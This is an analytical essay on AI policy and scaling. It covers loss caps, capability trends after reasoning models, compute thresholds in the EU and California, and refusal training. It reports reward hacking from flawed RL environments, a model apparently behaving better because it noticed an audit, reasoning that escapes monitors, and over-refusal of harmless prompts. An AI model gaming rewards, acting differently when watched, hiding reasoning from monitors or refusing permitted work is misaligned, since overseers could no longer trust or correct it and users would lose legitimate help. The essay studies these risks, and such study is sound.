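A one-time correction for reasoning training would probably not last, since o3 gained 6.5 points on o1 with almost no change in loss. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the drift across 19 reasoning models with public weights. These models had between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters and came out between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted

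index = constant + p × loss + q × release date

where the loss is that of the model before reasoning training, adjusted for its tokenizer. The fit explained 90% of the variation in index scores. At a fixed loss, the index rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same era, so about half of their progress (52%, with an interval of 35% to 75%) would have continued with no improvement in loss.

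A fixed limit on loss would therefore allow models that scored about 14 points higher two years later. To hold ability constant, developers would have to tighten the limit every year, and they wouldn't know by how much until they had measured the latest models. Ivanov concludes that a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. That would still be a considerable slowdown, and it might be the right amount.

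The estimate may not hold under an actual cap. If pretraining could no longer improve, laboratories would put more effort into reinforcement learning, and ability at a fixed loss might rise faster than 6.9 points a year. But it could rise more slowly if reasoning training eventually needs a better pretrained model. Larsen and colleagues are unsure which would happen, but they find it plausible that existing pretrained models are good enough for further training to produce a superhuman AI researcher. That system could probably build smarter ones despite the cap.

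### Making loss look worse

The second drawback, according to Kaplan, is that developers could easily raise their measured loss without making their final models weaker. 机器之心 lists several ways to do this. A developer could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, train on an additional objective, or let the format of the test text drift away from that of the training text. The finished model might be just as good after reinforcement learning.

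Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives every token containing Z a probability of zero. The loss on such a token is minus the logarithm of zero, which is infinite, so a single one in the test text makes the average loss infinite. The model could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this trick at once. They could find subtler ones by reading the training code and data, or by briefly training the model further to bring out abilities the developer had hidden.

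It can also be unclear what counts as a trick. Kaplan's examples include text diffusion, and Larsen and colleagues mention training a model to predict several tokens at once or to fill in masked words. All of these are legitimate research directions, and none trains a model only to predict the next token. A developer who adopts a new design in good faith could therefore end up with a poor or meaningless loss figure. The limit could not cover that design without a new definition of loss and a new fit between loss and ability.

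A capability index is harder for a developer to manipulate than pretraining loss. Customers do not pay for low pretraining loss, so a developer can report a worse figure and lose almost no revenue. To get a worse index score, the developer would have to weaken its product or misreport its results, and auditors are more likely to catch a false report of index results than of pretraining loss.

### Pressure toward reinforcement learning

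The third drawback Kaplan gives is that a limit on pretraining could make AI more dangerous. Laboratories would have a reason to train smaller pretrained models with far more reinforcement learning. They might even move ordinary next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, where the limit would not apply. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments (tasks with automatic rewards). If an environment's reward is flawed, intensive training can teach the model to exploit the flaw and to seek high scores in general. Some recently reported incidents involved such faulty environments.

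Kaplan argues that stronger pretraining is safer and supports this with misalignment scores from an automated audit of four models that went through post-training together. Lower scores are better.

| Model, from weakest to strongest pretraining | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The score falls by 16% from the weakest model to the strongest. Kaplan calls this result preliminary and notes that Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better because it noticed the audit. Results from four models from one company also can't show what would happen to a small model after much heavier reinforcement learning, which is the case the argument depends on.

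However, OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a human or automated monitor to read. GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had also become somewhat less legible, and Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. Kaplan accepts all of this but expects monitoring models to improve along with the models they watch. That may be true, but a better monitor is of limited use if the important reasoning never appears in the text. The third drawback is therefore less well supported than the first, which the loss and index figures directly support.

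Larsen and colleagues identify another side effect of a limit. Researchers would keep discovering better training methods that they could not use in their largest runs. If those methods leaked, or if a company broke the agreement, AI ability could quickly jump back toward its old trend. Larsen and colleagues would also restrict progress in training methods, but they still support the limit on loss because it would gain some time and set a standard that people could improve later.

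### Measures proposed instead

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and a research tool, since it helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. It is also a better guide to ability than total training compute, which current legal thresholds use. Alongside it, according to 机器之心, developers would track:

- a capability index measured after all training, such as Epoch's;
- results on internal tests of whether a model can evade monitoring;
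- how much AI speeds up AI research, and how much of that work still involves people.

Both companies have committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, so the evaluators could test models before release. Developers would also wait some days before using a new frontier model in their own capabilities research. According to oaoage, Anthropic also intends to share data with OpenAI and others.

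The two positions are closer than they appear in the debate, because Pachocki proposed limits based on loss "and other measurements" and conceded that loss does not reflect later training. An index measured after training would deal with the o3 problem, and it works for any architecture that can take the tests. But by the time it is measured, the possibly dangerous model already exists. Anthropic's version also relies mostly on private benchmarks, so outsiders could not recalculate a score without the company's cooperation. A developer could avoid some of the weaknesses of each approach by setting a provisional limit on loss before training and checking it against an index afterwards.

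### The faster fall in 2026

The values that Pachocki published also show that OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall unexpectedly fast in 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, plotted the loss against release date in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* and fitted two straight lines, leaving out an unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and METR's range is about four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

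Standard scaling laws suggest a slowdown instead. If compute grows by the same factor every year, reducible loss falls by the same percentage each year, so the absolute fall shrinks. Suppose the irreducible loss on OpenAI's code is 0.5 and the compute exponent is 0.154, as in the original Chinchilla fit. From a loss of 0.90, a fall of 0.022 in a year requires compute, or its equivalent in better methods, to grow by a factor of 1.4, while a fall of 0.156 requires a factor of about 25. Both assumed values could be well off, but under any fixed exponent, compute or efficiency must have started growing much faster.

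One possible reason is that AI now speeds up AI research. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues for a less dramatic explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. According to gw, when OpenAI succeeded around March 2026, it could apply two years of ordinary research at once and use the computing capacity that had built up. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model then code-named Spud as the result of two years of research. GPT-6.2 Astra followed five or six months later by gw's estimate, enough time for another large training run. gw regards this as the default explanation and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

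The earlier values fit this account well. Mowshowitz notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and began to improve with GPT-5.3. Loss had also fallen in a step before, by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which would have taken more than three years at METR's earlier rate. Averaged from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by about 0.04 a year, roughly twice the earlier rate and a quarter of the later one. If OpenAI was only catching up, the fall should slow once it uses up the backlog of ideas. It had not clearly slowed by November, when an unreleased model reached a loss of 0.732.

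Anthropic's curve is a useful check because a delay at OpenAI would not explain an acceleration at Anthropic. The company's loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude model in March 2023 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.02 a year. It then fell to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November, or about 0.04 a year. The rate doubled partly because the curve ends with an unreleased model, and METR also judges Anthropic's acceleration less clear than OpenAI's. Techkoll reports that METR thinks some of the difference between the companies may come from OpenAI's unusually flat loss before 2026. A plausible reading is that pretraining sped up at both companies and that a delay exaggerated the change at OpenAI.

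A change of tokenizer could also distort the curve. OpenAI switched to one with a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz raises the concern that the published values may not correct for this. A larger vocabulary usually divides the same text into fewer tokens, each harder to predict. If the new tokenizer used 10% fewer tokens on OpenAI's code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would equal about 0.81 on the old scale, and the fall from GPT-4 would be about 0.10 instead of almost nothing. An uncorrected change would make the curve look too flat before 2026 and exaggerate the acceleration. It could not produce the fall between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

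The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may be a measurement artefact. OpenAI says that its test sample is small, and recent models train more heavily on code, so loss on code may have improved more than prediction in general. Mowshowitz doubts that this accounts for the curve. In Ivanov's open-weight models, the relation between loss and the index was much the same on code, web pages and other text, so the choice of code is less of a worry. But those models were not OpenAI's, and results on a shared test set with several kinds of text would be better evidence.

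### Two trends that broke at different times

Loss and ability did not start improving faster at the same time. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on Epoch's public index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. Reasoning models appeared at roughly that time, while OpenAI's loss was almost flat. When the loss began to fall quickly in 2026, neither Epoch's index nor METR's showed a corresponding change in trend.

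METR suggested a possible explanation in a note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarizes. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, but benchmark scores also depend on how well it uses many output tokens to work through a problem. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly in the use of output tokens at some times and mainly in prediction at others. For the index to keep rising steadily in 2026, gains in the use of output tokens would have to slow as gains in prediction sped up. That could happen if a laboratory moved people and computing power from one to the other, but METR presents this only as a hypothesis.

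In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's index scores began to rise about twice as fast as before in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may simply have started large-scale reasoning training later, though many people credit coding agents for its acceleration. A later start could explain the index scores but not the faster fall in Anthropic's pretraining loss during 2026, because reasoning training happens after that loss is measured.

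### What the curves reveal about architecture

OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the designs behind these values, so outsiders cannot tell whether a new architecture contributed to the fall in loss. The curves also plot loss against date, but fitting a scaling law requires loss against compute, data or parameters. For this reason, Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same plot against training compute.

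Even an estimate of compute would not be enough without a value for the floor. The table below shows how much compute would have to increase, with the Chinchilla exponent of 0.154, to lower the loss from o3's 0.902 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 if nothing else had changed.

| Assumed floor on OpenAI's code | Required increase in compute |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3× |
| 0.50 | 17× |
| 0.65 | about 200× |

If OpenAI had used 20 times more compute, its methods would appear to have become less efficient under the first floor and about ten times more efficient under the last. All three floors are compatible with the published values, since Pachocki expects models to reach 0.68. Even an outsider who knew the exact compute could not tell whether the methods had improved, let alone whether the architecture had changed the exponent.

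Better data is at least as likely as a new architecture to explain an unexpected fall in loss. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined a typical model recipe from each year between 2019 and 2025 with a typical dataset from each year and tested the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 operations, newer data gave a 12-fold gain in compute efficiency and newer recipes a 3.7-fold gain. The newer recipes changed the optimizer and learning rate as well as the architecture. These models were tiny by current standards, though, and some architecture changes may help more at scale, as the LSTM comparison suggested.

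Ivanov's fit offers some indirect evidence about the step from loss to ability. It has no term for architecture, yet it explains 90% of the differences between open models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Architecture therefore probably does not shift the index much at a given loss and release date, at least among these models. But designs change over time, so the release date could absorb part of their effect. An average over many benchmarks could also hide weaknesses like those of recurrent models at recall.

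## Capability trends and compute thresholds after reasoning models

Many forecasts plot ability against release date, without using loss or compute. The slope of such a trend reflects everything developers changed over the period, from budgets to training methods, so the trend holds only while those changes continue at their usual pace. Reasoning models interrupted that pace, and they also cast doubt on laws that use training compute as a proxy for danger.

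### What the seven-month doubling predicted

METR's time horizon comes from two fits. METR records which tasks a model completes and how long skilled humans take on each task, then fits

probability of success = 1/(1 + e^-(β(ln h - ln t)))

where t is the human time, β sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the probability is 50%. The second fit is a straight line through ln h against release date. In METR's 2025 study, its slope meant that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The line explained 98% of the variation among frontier models, as Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) note in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*

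The longest horizon in March 2025 was about one hour. Doubling every seven months for the next 20 months gives 2^(20/7), or about 7 hours, in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update that month, reported horizons of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The 27-hour horizon was 3.7 times the prediction, and the old trend would not have reached it until about December 2027.

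The doubling time had been shrinking for a while. The estimates in the first three rows below come from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025).

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend | 210 days | 3.3× |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9× |
| 2025, to August | 135 days | 6.5× |
| METR's November 2026 estimate | about 110 days | 10× |

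Whether the trend broke depends on which doubling time is used as the baseline. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the exponential trend is intact because it compares recent progress with a doubling time of roughly four months, which is close to the pace of 2025. A forecaster who used the headline figure of seven months was badly wrong.

Updating the starting point reduces the error, but the error grows again if the slope stays the same. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours. Seven-month doubling from there gives 16 hours a year later, which reduces the error from a factor of 3.7 to 1.6. Under the original trend, models would complete month-long tasks (167 working hours) half the time by mid-2029. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026 moves that date to about June 2028 with the old slope and about September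 2027 with the new one.

### How much of the change is measurement error

The time horizons themselves are imprecise. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that the choice of tasks often makes them uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. The suite then had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. For recent models, replacing the logistic curve with reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35%. An error of a factor of 1.6 is therefore within the measurement uncertainty, but that uncertainty can't easily explain a factor of 3.7.

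METR's estimate of the doubling time is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. One possible bias has not been tested. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled people, the human times for those tasks are too short, which would also change the doubling time.

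Equal proportional increases in human time may also not be equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted results for 26 models on 228 tasks, allowing a curved relation between human time and difficulty. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, then rose steadily. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This can't explain the faster growth since March 2025, because the best models had already passed the flat stretch, which if anything made earlier growth look faster.

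The task suite changed as well, so the 27 hours and the earlier figures do not come from quite the same test. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) shows how hard the old suite had become to use. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, a little above what the old trend implied. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, so few tasks were left that could distinguish it from a stronger model. Cotra then guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by December. The November measurement is much closer to the original forecast, though METR made it on new, harder tasks.

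### Epoch AI's test for a break

A faster trend could reflect a single break or steady acceleration, and the two lead to different forecasts. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared them on four metrics.

| Metric | What it covers | Earliest end of the training data | Evidence of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | Many benchmarks | June 2024 | Strong |
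| METR's 50% time horizon, as a logarithm | Mostly software tasks | January 2024 | Strong |
| Combined mathematics index | Competition and research-level problems | September 2024 | Strong |
| WeirdML V2 index | Unusual machine-learning problems | January 2025 | None |

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each metric. The simplest was one straight line for all models. Another used two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, which allowed both a jump and a change of slope. A third had a single bend, placed where it best fit the data. The other five curve upward, from a line with a slight logarithmic acceleration, through a quadratic, a power law and an exponential, to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

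A flexible curve can always fit past data better than a stiff one, so Epoch AI scored the curves on data they had not been fitted to, in a procedure called expanding-window validation:

1. Fit each curve to the results available up to some date.
2. Predict later results and record the typical error, mainly over the next six months.
3. Add one more result to the training data and repeat.

Epoch AI also checked whether the ranking depended on individual results by leaving out one model, or one block of days, at a time. A curve counted as one of the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these checks. Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways, such as using only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases, and the broad conclusions held in all four.

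Across the first three metrics, the two separate lines predicted best. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But on any single metric, several of the upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well. The test is therefore much stronger evidence that progress sped up than that it has settled at a new constant rate.

Epoch AI's later ECI data fit a single break followed by a straight line better than a continuing acceleration. In these data, the frontier has grown by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The best score rose by 13.4 points from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, or about 15 a year. It rose by another 12.5 points from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, again about 15 a year. If the best score had grown by 6 points a year from GPT-4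 onward, it would have been about 146 in June 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, almost three years ahead at that rate.

The test is of limited use for forecasting the next break, because Epoch AI already knew which models were reasoning models when it drew the two lines. A forecaster in mid-2024 had no reasoning models to fit and could not have drawn the second line. By the grades used for scaling laws, this is a refit, and it became possible only after developers had released several reasoning models.

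### What the break could mean

Within a few months, developers trained models more heavily with reinforcement learning, had them write out their reasoning, and let them use more computation per answer. Epoch AI calls its split between reasoning and non-reasoning models imperfect for this reason. The bend in the ECI trend also matches the arrival of reasoning models only roughly, since it came in April 2024, about five months before OpenAI released o1-preview.

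Pairs of related models provide further evidence of the jump. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same pretrained network as its ordinary model V3, and R1 scored 139.7 on the ECI against 133.1 for V3. Alibaba released two versions of Qwen3-235B in July 2025, and the version trained for long reasoning scored 144.8 against 139.0 for the other. In both pairs the 90% intervals do not overlap. Gains of six or seven points with the same architecture equal about a year of progress at the old rate. These pairs can't show which of the simultaneous changes mattered most, and they do little to explain why later reasoning models improved faster.

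The acceleration may also be narrower than it appears from the metrics. The three metrics that sped up lean toward mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning is easy to apply because a computer can check the answers. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools, and Epoch AI thinks recent training may not have targeted such conditions. But the test could easily have missed a break in WeirdML, which had only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

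METR's November update included tasks without checkable answers. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show a gap in current ability, but without similar results for older models, nobody can tell whether ability on such tasks has also begun to rise faster.

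*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark time horizons with estimates OpenAI and Google have published of how long a task their models can complete in real internal work. For September 2026, converting the best ECI score into a time horizon gives 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Part of the gap comes from the conversion, which is an extrapolation and not a METR measurement. Part may also come from tasks that nobody could complete, an objection Naam discusses. If more than a fifth of a company's tasks were impossible, no model could reach 80% overall. Still, a gap of more than a hundredfold is a strong reason not to read a benchmark horizon as the length of job a model can be left to do.

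Agreement between the three metrics is weaker confirmation than it looks, because they track largely the same models and the ECI includes mathematics tests too. Benchmark writers also choose problems that separate current models, and since 2024 these have often been problems where long reasoning helps. This shift in what people measure could make progress look faster in every index at once. The model pairs are evidence against this being the full explanation, because both models in a pair faced the same generation of tests, but it could explain some of the steeper slope.

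Ge and colleagues dispute that the growth is exponential. They fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons and placed its inflection point, where growth begins to slow, in June 2025. An S-curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. Horizons were about two hours in June 2025, so the curve could not rise much above four, and Claude Opus 4.5 passed that within months. Their more elaborate model multiplies two S-curves, one for base ability and one for reasoning, with inflection points in November 2024 and June 2026. Its projection stayed close to METR's seven-month line until July 2026 and then flattened, which also leaves it far below 27 hours. They did not offer either curve as a rigorous forecast. Their underlying idea is that reasoning gave a boost that will run out unless another new method replaces it, and this could still happen at a higher level of ability.

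The new slope may already be too low. METR concluded in November 2026 that capabilities at Anthropic had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. Much of the earlier period came after reasoning models arrived, so this would be a further change in the slope, and it would not have required a new architecture.

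### Training compute as a proxy for danger

Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. Developers who exceed it must report critical safety incidents, and those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a safety framework.

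By the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, 10^25 operations are enough to train a dense model of about 290 billion parameters on 5.8 trillion tokens, and 10^26 are enough to train one of about 910 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens. Both thresholds rely on a series of fits in which more compute gives lower loss, lower loss gives more ability, and more ability brings more danger. A fixed threshold is a good proxy for danger only if the relationship between compute and ability stays roughly the same as when legislators chose the number.

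Changes in design and training have moved that curve a long way. The compute figures below come from the formula 6ND, where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens, both as published by Meta and DeepSeek.

| Model | Design | Training operations | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B (July 2024) | Dense | 3.8 × 10^25 | 129.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | Mixture-of-experts | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133.1 |
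| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | V3 with reasoning training | 3.3 × 10^24 plus reasoning training | 139.7 |

Llama is well above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek's V3 used less than a tenth as much compute and scored slightly higher, though the difference is within the error. R1 scored clearly higher than both, and it would have reached the threshold only if its reasoning training had used twice as much compute as V3's pretraining. A regulator who relied on compute alone would therefore have examined only Llama, which scored lowest. The mixture-of-experts design explains only part of the difference, because DeepSeek also had better data and benefited from five more months of general progress.

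Training-compute thresholds do not count the computation a model uses to answer questions. A model uses about two operations per active parameter for each token it writes. With 50 billion active parameters, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 10^14 operations, and one with 100,000 tokens of reasoning takes 10^16. The longer answer may be far better, but the model's training compute is the same. A billion of these longer answers would use as much compute as a training run at the European threshold of 10^25 operations.

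SB 53 does count the operations used for reinforcement learning, which is an advantage over the proposed limit on pretraining loss. But it doesn't account for how much capability each operation adds. If the move to reasoning was worth about ten times more pretraining compute, as an estimate cited by Gundlach and colleagues suggests, then a reasoning model trained with 10^25 operations (the European threshold) matches an older kind of model trained with 10^26 (the Californian threshold).

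### McCandlish's disclosure

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 training operations, some of them considerably fewer. These included models that had advanced the frontier. He attributed much of the recent gain in ability to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). As AI does more of the research on algorithms, ability could rise even faster without much larger training runs.

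The figure includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*, so omitting later training does not explain why the models fall below the threshold. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov notes that "most" allows for exceptions. Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26, in which case the Californian threshold would still cover them.

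The statement has direct consequences for SB 53. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that relying on 10^26 alone can miss capable models, and that an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, had fallen outside the rules for this reason. Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported the law. Since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for large developers, and McCandlish wants regulators to also consider what models can do and how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors and that the lower threshold would therefore add more models from Anthropic than from most of them. A company asking for a rule that burdens it more is fairly credible on this point, but outsiders can't check the efficiency claim because laboratories keep their training compute secret.

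Compute per model has also become a poor guide to a company's resources. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's computing costs at just under $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, less than 2% of that quarter's spending. The rest can pay for experiments, other training runs and answers to users, none of which counts toward the threshold for a given model.

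Lower compute requirements would also make agreements between countries harder to verify. backslashN describes one proposal, Plan A, in which developers could safely publish better algorithms because inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. With the same chip, 10^26 operations take about 29,000 chips for 100 days, and 10^25 take about 2,900. The smaller cluster is much easier to hide. If developers can reach frontier ability without the larger cluster, inspectors have to find many more sites, and each published improvement lowers the required size again.

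### Testing intervals in company policies

AI developers' early safety policies called for testing a model again after a set increase in effective compute, which counts improvements in algorithms as if they were extra operations. The multiple was two in OpenAI's 2023 framework, four in Anthropic's 2023 policy and six in Google DeepMind's 2024 framework. The idea was that a model could not become much more dangerous between tests.

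That depends on how much ability increases when effective compute grows by a given multiple. The table compares the growth in time horizon between tests under METR's two doubling times, assuming that effective compute grows tenfold a year.

| Multiple | Time between tests | Horizon growth, 7-month doubling | Horizon growth, 3.6-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× (OpenAI) | 3.6 months | 1.4× | 2× |
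| 4× (Anthropic) | 7.2 months | 2× | 4× |
| 6× (Google DeepMind) | 9.3 months | 2.5× | 6× |

If developers test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, the horizon quadruples between tests under the new trend, instead of doubling as before. To keep the original margin, they would have to test after every doubling of effective compute.

Effective compute depends on scaling laws, because a developer has to estimate how many extra operations would match the gain from a better method. If the developer bases the estimate on pretraining loss, reasoning training adds nothing to it, and the move from GPT-4o to o3 would not have triggered a test at any multiple of effective compute. The policies had other triggers that could catch such a case. OpenAI's policy also called for tests after a major algorithmic breakthrough, and Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's added intervals of about three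 months of elapsed time or fine-tuning progress.

All three companies have moved away from fixed multiples. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework replaced the sixfold rule with regular tests of its most powerful models, meant to give warning before a model reaches a dangerous level. OpenAI's April 2025 version covers every frontier model it plans to release, as well as smaller updates that turn out unexpectedly capable. Anthropic first added a trigger for six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements, and in 2026 moved to periodic risk reports. The newer rules can cover gains from reasoning training, but they leave more to the developer's judgment. To decide whether an update is unexpectedly capable, the developer needs a forecast, and an informal forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a fixed twofold threshold.

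Outsiders who measure capabilities directly may not be able to publish their evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators saw internal evidence that no compute figure could have supplied. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

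### Thresholds as a first filter

Those who defend compute thresholds mostly accept that compute is a poor measure of danger, but argue that it makes a good first filter. A developer knows roughly how much compute a run will use before it starts, whereas capabilities can be tested only once a model exists. Counting operations costs little, and the threshold spares thousands of small developers from expensive tests. Regulators can then examine the few models that exceed it and decide which are dangerous.

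This is a good answer to the case of Llama 3.1, because catching a fairly harmless model just means some paperwork for its developer. It works poorly for R1 or the Claude models under 10^26, because later tests, however good, are never run on a model that the filter misses. A filter therefore has to be set low enough to catch nearly every dangerous model, even if it also catches many harmless ones.

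This defence fits the European rules better than the Californian ones. The European Commission can designate a model below 10^25 as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users, and the developer of a model above that threshold can argue that it should not be classified that way. California's SB 53 has no comparable way to add an individual model below 10^26. From 2027 a state agency is to review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes, but these take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

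Lowering California's threshold to 10^25, as Anthropic proposes, would help for a limited time. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, the rate Ho and colleagues estimated for pretraining, a tenfold cut offsets about 27 months of progress, or about 13 if efficiency improves twice as fast. Both figures treat progress as a steady multiplier, which the comparison of LSTMs and transformers gives reason to doubt, and neither includes another jump like the one reasoning models brought. Legislators could write a schedule of falling thresholds into the law, but they would have to base it on a trend like the seven-month doubling. A rule that lets regulators change the threshold quickly, and add individual models when tests show an unexpected ability, depends much less on accurate forecasts.

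## How much refusal training a reasoning model needs

Developers plan refusal training by the number of examples rather than operations. The usual rule of thumb, that a few hundred to a few thousand examples are enough, comes from chat models, which answer without writing out their reasoning first.

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned three early open models with 7 or 13 billion parameters on 20,000 general instructions plus between 100 and 2,000 safety examples. Each safety example paired a harmful instruction with a safe response from GPT-3.5, usually a refusal. With no safety examples, the smaller LLaMA model responded unsafely to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially with no clear loss of general ability. With 2,000 examples, the model was overcautious on more than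 half of 50 harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a question about killing weeds.

Bianchi and colleagues did not fit an equation or state an error for this rule, and they say they do not know whether the number stays constant as models grow. Even in their experiments, the wording of the examples mattered, because training on harmful questions protected less well against harmful instructions than training on instructions did. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) points out that Bianchi and colleagues' data contained no examples designed to prevent over-refusal, which may explain some of the overcaution.

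The rule could fail in two ways for a reasoning model. Reasoning training might erase refusals the model had already learned, and the usual number of examples might be too small to restore them.

### Whether earlier refusals survive reasoning training

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the loss with a harmful score, the percentage of 1,000 harmful test prompts for which an automated moderator judges the model's answer harmful. They compared an instruction-tuned Qwen model of 32 billion parameters with three reasoning models that they describe as built on it. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

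| Model | GPQA accuracy | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 40.4% | 16.7 |
| LIMO | 49.5% | 29.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 55.6% | 50.7 |
| s1.1 | 58.6% | 60.4 |

The score more than tripled from the first row to the last, rising by 43.7 percentage points, which the paper wrongly calls a 43.7% increase. The models whose reasoning improved most also lost the most safety. Three models are too few to establish a law, but architecture can't explain the safety loss, because the network layout is the same in every row.

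The loss was similar in the smaller, 7-billion-parameter versions. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the same test on them in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* and got 18.6 for Qwen and 55.1 for s1.1. The two papers share an author, so they are not fully independent.

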